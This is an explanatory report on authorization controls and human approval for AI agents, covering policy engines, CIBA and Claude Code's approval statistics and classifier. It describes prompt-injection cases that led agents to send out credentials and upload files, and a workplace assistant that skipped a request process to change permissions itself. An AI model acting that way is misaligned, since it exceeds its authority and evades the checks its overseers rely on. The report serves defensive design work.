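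For Alice, that step could be a program that takes only a supplier number and an amount from each invoice, checks them against the register and the company's orders, and gets the bank details from the register. The supplier check would stop the payment to the stranger, and the ratchet ensures that no agent can skip the check.

### What Cloudflare leaves open

Silverlock thinks companies can already build many of the controls for an agent that acts under one person's authority. Standards exist for short-lived credentials, recording a chain of delegations, and tying a token to a key. He suggests starting with one agent, giving it a credential for each task instead of a permanent key, and routing its tool calls and network connections through enforcement points. No standard covers the ratchet, the coordination between harness and network, or the shared log format. A company would have to build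 these parts or buy them, perhaps from Cloudflare.

He does not think anyone can yet build a complete system for agents that serve several people. Suppose Alice and her colleague Bob share an assistant, and only Alice may see revenue figures. If the assistant summarises a discussion using a source that only she can read, it could leak the figures when it uses that summary to answer Bob's question. Restricting the assistant to what both of them may see would prevent this but make it less useful to Alice. The assistant may also store an answer computed with Alice's permissions and later give it to Bob.

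The system could label each item with the authority under which the agent obtained it, then compare the labels with the permissions of whoever is asking, both before an item enters the model's context and before it returns an answer. But the model mixes its sources when it writes, and the system cannot rely on it to keep the labels attached. Silverlock cites CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office work in which privacy violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%.

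For now, the model covers only runs with one authority that the system fixes in advance. A shared assistant would have to either start a separate run for each person or use only the permissions they all have.

### AC4A: permissions on resources

Cloudflare's model assumes that the system can describe each permitted action precisely. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) does this by attaching permissions to resources. An application arranges its resources in a tree, such as years, months and days for a calendar. A permission combines part of the tree with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026.

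When an agent makes a call, the application works out which resources it needs, and AC4A subtracts those that the user has granted for that action. If anything is left over, AC4A refuses. Suppose Alice has let A read the invoices for January and February, and A requests the whole first quarter:

{January, February, March} − {January, February} = {March}.

March is left over, so the whole call fails until Alice grants it.

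The same permissions apply to agents that use a web browser. Before an agent receives a page, AC4A covers the parts the agent may not read or use. Otherwise, an agent without access to a payment tool might find a "Pay" button on a website.

Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A in two case studies with agents based on GPT-5.4-mini. In one, AC4A protected the records of old tic-tac-toe games. In the other, an agent booked a flight using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked a request for July when the user had granted only June, and it blocked access to credit card details until the user allowed it. These tests show that the mechanism works, but Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves. They didn't measure how many attacks AC4A stops or how much work it disrupts, so there are no success rates to compare with other systems.

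Each application supplies its own subtraction function, and a mistake in it could let any call through. Sharma and Grossman consider the check safe as long as the function never returns resources outside the original request. That condition is too weak, because a function that always returned nothing would satisfy it, and the check would then approve every call.

AC4A also has no direct way to limit an amount. An application would have to model "checkout under $200" as a separate resource, and Alice's €500 limit would need the same workaround. Permissions last until someone removes them, regardless of what the agent has read since. If the finance team had granted permission for all three steps, AC4A would let the agent send the account history out.

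### Progent: rules for tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about tools instead. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool depending on their arguments. For example, a rule might allow email only to Alice's accountant. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. AC4A can define one permission for an invoice however the agent reaches it, whereas Progent needs a rule for every tool that can reach it. But Progent can compare numbers, so it could enforce the €500 limit directly.

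A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. The model can propose changes later, because some tasks are unclear at the start. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, nobody knows which tools the agent needs until it opens the email.

Progent uses a solver, a program that can settle logical questions of this kind exactly, to compare the current rules P with the proposed rules P′. Let A(P) be the set of calls that P allows. If

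A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not, and Progent adopts them automatically. Any other change needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, another collection of attacks on agents, using GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the rules:

| Benchmark | Successful attacks without Progent | Successful attacks with Progent |
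|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The researchers report that the agents could still complete users' tasks. The reductions are large, but they provide little evidence about the solver. The researchers set Progent to approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the approval step could not have stopped an attack in these tests. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first rules, which by themselves reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. This suggests that a model can write usefully narrow rules if it writes them before reading anything hostile.

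Progent's rules can change in response to what the agent reads, but they differ from Cloudflare's ratchet in two ways. Progent can add a permission mid-task if someone approves, while under the ratchet a run can never regain a permission it has lost. Progent's rules also check a call's arguments without tracking where the data in them came from. Progent's model could propose removing the support tool once the agent has read a ledger, but it doesn't have to. If it didn't, a rule that allows support cases would let the account history through. Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

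### Adding agents to an existing policy

Neither AC4A nor Progent is mainly about how an agent several hops away gets its authority. *Overlaying Governance*, from June 2026, starts from a company's existing relationship-based policy and adds agents to it. In this framework, Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, let an agent use a resource only if it belongs to both of these sets:

allowed agents = agents in scope ∩ agents with delegated authority.

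An agent is in scope if it has an active session in the project, department or other part of the organisation that the resource belongs to. It has delegated authority if an unbroken chain of delegations leads to it from a person who is allowed to use the resource. Delegations can carry conditions, such as an expiry time.

The framework is compositional because a company can add these rules to different policies, such as one for documents and another for code, without rewriting the rules for people. Ibrahim and Li prove that adding them leaves people's permissions unchanged, and that an agent gets access only when an authorized person, a valid chain and an active session support it. The system checks the current relationships at each request. If Alice withdraws her delegation to A, B's next request fails too, unless B has another valid chain.

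The researchers measured how much the agent rules slowed checks, using synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack and running 1,000 operations in each of 13 cases. In the largest case, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 relationships, the median check took about 6.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without the rules. The mean time was 2.2 times as long with the rules, so some checks became much slower. The tests measured only speed and involved no working agents or attacks.

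The proof does not guarantee that agents receive only the permissions Alice wants to delegate, because the core rules use the same delegation relationship for every permission. If Alice may both read and pay invoices, and she delegates to A and A delegates to B, then B has a valid chain for both actions. To restrict the agents to reading, her company would have to add a condition to the delegation or put payments in a separate scope. Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment of how scopes narrow to future work.

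The framework also does not track what agents have read. In one example, a planner agent asks a second agent to read a document and a third to change some code. A malicious document cannot make the second agent change the code, because that agent has no permission to change it. But if the second agent's report misleads the planner, the planner can issue a valid delegation for the change.

### Who writes the policy

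All of these systems depend on someone writing a good policy. Under Cloudflare's model, a company writes one template for each type of task, however many times the task runs. This suits a nightly comparison of ledgers, but probably not an assistant whose users ask for something new every hour.

AC4A requires someone to map each call or part of a web page to the resources it uses. Sharma and Grossman made a working map for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. AC4A also shows the agent any part of a page that the map leaves out. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these maps the system's most significant practical limitation.

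A model can do some of this work, but what it has read beforehand matters. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hidden instructions in a tool's output could cause Progent's updates to loosen the rules. The warning seems to concern an earlier version, since Progent now requires approval for any expansion. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval, so asking a person might be practical. But if the approver accepts everything, the original weakness returns. In AC4A's automatic mode, called YOLO, a model keeps granting permissions until the agent's call succeeds. Its designers say this provides no security beyond a log.

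It seems reasonable to let a model draft a policy from Alice's request and narrow it later without asking her, but the model should not be able to widen the policy by itself after reading an invoice. Even the first draft may be wrong, because if Alice writes "deal with the unpaid invoices", the model has to guess whether she wants any of them paid.

### When history restricts too much

A ratchet with broad categories also blocks harmless work. If every invoice counts as protected data, B cannot email a supplier to ask about a missing order number. The company could classify invoices more finely, but then something has to classify each one correctly before the harness releases it.

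Silverlock acknowledges the problem and proposes using the logs to improve the templates. If many successful runs never use a permission, the system suggests removing it. If legitimate tasks keep failing because a permission is missing, the system suggests adding it. A person decides, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine, and an unused permission may be there for rare emergencies. Changes apply only to later runs, so they don't help someone whose task has just failed.

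He gives no figures for how much work the ratchet would block. It could be a lot, since AgentCap blocked a noticeable share of legitimate work on InjecAgent by checking individual calls alone. The model leaves some high-risk actions for a person to approve, but that person cannot restore a permission that the ratchet has removed.

### Keeping track across organisations

The ratchet works only if every enforcement point has the current state of the run. They must all confirm a change to that state before the model receives the protected data, and if one fails to respond, the harness withholds the data. For example, if ten enforcement points each independently failed to confirm one change in a thousand, about 1% of changes would block the run.

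This is a form of per-hop acceptance in which the intermediaries accept a change to the rules. G only has to stop accepting payments when the state changes, which is much easier to do well than judging whether Alice wanted a payment.

If B belongs to an outside bookkeeping firm, the firm's software would have to report what B has read and give up permissions when Alice's company requires it. Alice's company has no direct way to verify either. The state may also be confidential, since it can reveal which sensitive records a run has accessed. Silverlock treats a remote tool server as a separate boundary with its own onward connections, and Ibrahim and Li assume a single central system that all parties trust. The safest course for Alice's company may be to assume it loses control of anything it sends to the firm, and to decide before each transfer whether to send it.

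### Limits on combined access

Surapani and colleagues identify two main gaps in agent authorization: enforcement at the moment of action, and limits on what an agent may learn by combining permitted sources. Of their seven requirements for a sound system, existing mechanisms satisfy the limits on combining sources least. They reviewed literature up to mid-2026 and found no mechanism that limits an agent's total use of information according to its original task. Checks on individual calls cannot detect when an agent exceeds such a limit, so the violation is discovered only in a later audit.

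Cloudflare's model fills part of this gap. It can stop the account history from leaving by any route that the policy closes in time. But it does not limit what an agent infers from everything it has read, or what it includes in an answer that the policy allows. Suppose Alice's manager asks an assistant with permission to read the team's calendars, email and expenses to summarize the team's availability. The assistant could infer that Alice is looking for another job and mention this in the summary. Every read would be within the ceiling, and the summary would go to someone entitled to receive it.

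## Human approval of agent requests

Both Progent and Cloudflare's model leave some decisions to a person, who may know things that no policy covers, such as what the user wanted. The careless approver in Progent's tests was fairly realistic, because users of the coding agent Claude Code approve about 97% of its permission requests. An approval step can still be useful if it is carefully designed and has a good rule for when to ask.

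### An assistant that skipped the request

In *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* (Biometric Update, November 2026), Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a test of a workplace assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do this. Vuppala does not say whether the attempt succeeded.

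He then proposes a workflow to prevent this, using the example of a hypothetical employee, Emily, who wants to view a dashboard about a customer called Acme. He reports no measurements of this design.

1. The system takes Emily's identity from her signed-in session. The assistant finds the dashboard in a catalog that lists only what she may know about, and asks her to choose if two dashboards match.
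2. A policy check confirms that Emily works on the Acme account and may request viewing access.
3. The assistant shows Emily exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the workflow records the assistant, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.
4. The request system compares the submission with this record, verifies the caller, accepts the request once and returns a tracking number.
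5. A designated approver decides whether to grant access. A separate provisioning service then reads the details from the record, checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard, and asks the application to make the change.

Emily confirms that she wants to ask for access, and the approver decides whether she gets it. If she then tells the assistant to "just give me access", the assistant may again try to grant it directly, but its connection only lets it check permissions, and the application refuses the change.

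That refusal would have stopped the assistant in the test. An assistant with an administrator's credentials could skip the approval as easily as it skipped the request, so an approval step works only if the agent cannot act without approval.

### What the person sees

Emily can judge her request because it names a person, a dashboard and a level of access. Many approval prompts are harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of agents and users' files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those reports, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, so a few involved both.

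The approval prompts showed commands instead of their effects on files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A person needs to see the exact command to make a sound decision, but that may not be enough. They also need to know what the command will change and whether anyone can undo it.

### Binding the approval to one action

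The system must carry out the same action that the person approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites recent work on "approval laundering", in which the action carried out differs from the one approved, and proposes approvals that take an action's consequences into account. In Emily's case, a different dashboard or access level requires a new confirmation. The record uses system identifiers because a display name can change after she approves it.

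The service that carries out the action can apply a simple test:

allow = (request = approved request) ∧ (now < expiry) ∧ (approval unused).

The symbol ∧ means "and". For a payment, the first comparison would have to cover the payee, the amount and the account. If it covered only the name of the payment tool, the agent could use one approval to pay anyone.

Expiry matters because circumstances can change while a request is waiting. For example, Emily may move off the Acme account, so the provisioning service also rechecks her eligibility before the application grants access.

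Limiting an approval to a single use is difficult because replies can get lost. Suppose the request system saves Emily's request but the assistant never receives the reply. The assistant can't tell whether the request arrived, so it tries again. If the system treats the second message as new, it creates a duplicate, and with a payment it might pay a supplier twice. If it rejects the message because the approval has already been used, the assistant still can't tell what happened. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry from the same caller returns the original tracking number and creates nothing new, so the approval permits only one effect even if the assistant sends several messages.

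### Proof that a person agreed

If an agent can approve its own requests, a recorded approval does not show that a person agreed. Vuppala thinks a signed-in session may be enough for routine requests, but for riskier ones he wants evidence that the agent cannot produce. One option is a passkey, a cryptographic key that a person's device uses only after they unlock it. Another is a biometric check with liveness detection, which tests whether a living person is present.

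The approval prompt should also come from somewhere the agent doesn't control. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes a "URL mode" for the Model Context Protocol. In this mode, a tool server can send the user's browser to a trusted web page to approve a payment or enter a password, so that the sensitive details never pass through the agent's software.

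South also describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs an Intent Mandate for the general instruction and then a Cart Mandate for a specific purchase. If the user has authorized a task in advance, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase precisely meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate. A Cart Mandate generated this way doesn't show that the user saw the purchase, so the user's protection comes from the conditions in the Intent Mandate.

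A user may genuinely give an agent an instruction that someone else wrote. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes a February 2026 test in which an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like ordinary work. One of its steps told Claude Code to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. A passkey tap would have proved only that the employee had approved the prompt. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, or blocking the outside address, would have stopped the theft.

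### CIBA: approval on another device

An agent may need approval hours after its user has walked away. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets it ask on another device, usually the user's phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define the standard, which they designed for uses such as confirming a payment at a shop till. With an agent, it would work like this:

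1. The agent's software authenticates to the token server. It sends the scope it wants, one item that identifies the user and, optionally, a short text called a binding message.
2. The server checks the request and immediately returns a request identifier with an expiry time, which is two minutes in the standard's example.
3. The server contacts the user on their phone. The user proves who they are and approves or refuses.
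4. The agent's software gets the result in one of three ways. In poll mode, it keeps asking the server, by default at least five seconds apart. In ping mode, the server notifies it that a result is ready to collect. In push mode, the server sends it the tokens directly.
5. Once the software has exchanged the identifier for tokens, the identifier stops working.

South recommends CIBA for agents because the agent can continue other parts of the job while it waits, but the standard does not by itself provide the exact approval Emily gave.

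In ordinary CIBA, the user approves the release of a token. The request identifier works only once, but the token may work for many calls until it expires, and the server may also issue a refresh token. A company could add Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a request name one action on one resource. CIBA allows extensions but requires servers to ignore parameters they don't recognise, so if the company's server did not support this one, the user might approve a broad scope without seeing the specific action or resource.

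The binding message was meant for someone looking at two screens, such as a customer checking that a shop's till and their phone show the same short code. A user who has left the agent running has only the phone, so they have nothing to compare the code with. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires the message in its version of CIBA and uses it to state a purpose in plain language, which is more helpful to this user. But the client supplies the message, so if the agent writes it, a misled agent can misdescribe its request.

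CIBA also lets anyone who can start a request pester the user. To prevent this, the standard offers an optional user code, a secret that the user must give the client before each request. The standard suggests that clients that already have a secure session with the user can usually go without the code. The client must not store the code, so this protection doesn't suit an agent working while its user is away. A company using CIBA for agents would therefore need another limit on how often agents can send requests.

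Otsuka and colleagues conclude that CIBA cannot keep up with the number of decisions autonomous agents make. It seems better suited to occasional exceptions, such as South's example of a signing bonus that exceeds the company's limit.

### How often people approve Claude Code's requests

Anthropic's Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask for approval before changing a file, running most commands or using the network. Anthropic later reported that approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, appeared within weeks.

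Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains a feature first tested in March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of the agent's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate was 97% by August.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Comparing individual permission requests with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work, but only 3% of individual requests. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they do seem to read plans more closely than requests.

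Many users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Approving automatically and interrupting when needed may be a sensible way to supervise edits that are easy to reverse, but it works less well for payments, because the money may be gone by the time anyone interrupts.

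### A controlled test of what people catch

Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

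The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, which reviews actions in place of a person, blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. The published figures give all four combinations:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

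Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped by itself. Those six were among 116 that the classifier missed. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so perhaps some commands were hard for both to recognise.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may be because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Fatigue can explain only part of the problem, since testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even at the beginning.

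The results are striking, but they come from the company that sells the classifier, which had just decided to make it the default. The testers were working on someone else's code, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew someone was assessing them, which should have made them more careful. The study provides little evidence about simpler requests such as Emily's.

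There is still little other evidence. Another controlled study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), uses a simulated agent that takes actions beyond the user's request. It compares how well three methods block these actions: a person's approval of each action, automated review, and rules that people without a software background write in plain language. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), no earlier study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests. Research on older permission prompts is consistent with Anthropic's results. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites studies showing that people may see a request on the screen without understanding it, and that they pay less attention to repeated warnings over time.

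### Replacing some approvals

Anthropic first reduced the number of prompts with a sandbox, a restricted environment in which an agent can work without asking. Claude Code's sandboxed commands can change files only in the working directory and connect only to approved servers. The user gets a prompt when a command tries to go further. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reported that sandboxing had cut prompts by 84% in internal use.

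The figure measures interruptions, not how much harm the sandbox prevented. Anthropic warns that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read. In one case, an outside researcher hid instructions and an attacker's API key in a file that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could read. The agent used the key to upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network rules allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the approved list, and approving an address in effect approved everything an agent could do there.

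The classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, deals with some of the remaining decisions. Reading files and editing files within the project do not need its approval. For other actions, a fast filter makes a cautious yes-or-no decision, and a slower stage reasons about anything the filter flags. Anthropic tested both versions on three sets of actions:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
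|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure represents only about nine actions, so the true rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 30%).

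In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite shared history. An approval that does not specify the action it covers creates the same problem.

Newer tests are more favourable but measure different things. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks and a held-out set then fell from 12% to 7%. In a Trajectory Labs evaluation, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against the latest models without auto mode, so most of the protection in that test came from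 the models.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not be entirely due to auto mode.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

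### When agents pass on the request for approval

Suppose Emily's assistant gives part of a job to a second agent, which then needs her approval for an action. The second agent describes the action to the assistant, which sends Emily a summary. She may see "The helper needs permission to finish the report" when the action would email the report to an outside address. This can happen even if neither agent is malicious, since a hidden instruction could have misled the second agent.

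Anthropic avoids a similar problem by removing the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the classifier's input. Otherwise, the agent could persuade the classifier that an action was safe. When Anthropic's engineers left this material in, the classifier did worse at catching overeager actions. They also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls, but without the user's messages, it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

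When a person must approve an agent's request, it seems sensible for software outside the agent to build the prompt from the actual call and show it beside the user's original request. If the agent's explanation is useful, the prompt can include it separately, labeled as the agent's account.

Delegation can also make an agent's own idea look like the user's instruction. In Claude Code, a sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so a classifier that checked only the sub-agent would treat the whole task as authorized. Anthropic also checks the task when the main agent delegates it, and can block the delegation at that point. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did, but if it finds a problem, it only adds a warning for the main agent. The warning may keep a poisoned result from spreading, but it cannot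 reverse an action the sub-agent has already completed, such as a payment.

Asking for approval at every hop multiplies the number of prompts. If a job involves 20 actions and three agents each ask Emily about every one, she gets 60 prompts instead of 20. That is past the point where Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. Having her approve the same action three times also adds little protection, because she is likely to make the same mistake each time.

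An approval can go unchecked when each service relies on another to check it. For example, a gateway might forward a payment request because it carries an approval, without comparing the two. If the finance server relies on the gateway to have done that, it might pay an amount the user did not approve. It would be safer to ask the user once, send the signed approval with the request, and have the service that holds the resource compare the approval with the final arguments.

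That service should also check who gave the approval. If an outside bookkeeping firm runs the second agent, the firm's employee may have authority over the agent but not over the company's money.

Even a well-built prompt may not show what the agent has already read, which is where task-wide limits can help.

### Asking less often

The OpenID Foundation's paper warned in October 2025 that people will face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and that approving them by reflex will weaken security. In one of its examples, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to where it gets the most clicks. This produces hundreds of calls within seconds, far too many to approve separately. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but South argues that this cannot mean approving every action. The paper proposes three alternatives:

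- **Policy as code:** an administrator or user sets limits in advance, such as a budget, and the system enforces them.
- **Intent-based authorization:** the user approves a goal in ordinary language, and the system translates it into specific permissions.
- **Risk-based authorization:** the system permits routine actions and uses CIBA to ask about unusual ones.

South does not test these alternatives, and each moves the difficult judgement somewhere else. With intent-based authorization, for example, a user might approve "Book my travel" without knowing how much the resulting permissions let the agent spend. Showing them the spending limit before they agree would help.

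Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of what risk-based approval could achieve. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a person reviews everything the classifier flags. If the classifier's error rates carry over, it would flag about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. The person would get about 48 prompts, one in six of them for a dangerous action, instead of the 10,000 prompts needed to review every action. The fast filter alone would flag about one more dangerous action but produce about 860 prompts.

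*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly treats human attention as a limited budget, and each approval request uses some of it. With fewer requests, nobody would see the other two dangerous actions before they happened. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those actions could do, so a company might require approval for every large payment even if the classifier labeled it safe.

A fair comparison should also count how much work a control prevents and how much of people's time it takes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* measures both. The plain-language rules in that study can tell the agent to ask in certain cases, so a person may still have to answer prompts even when the rules are written in advance.
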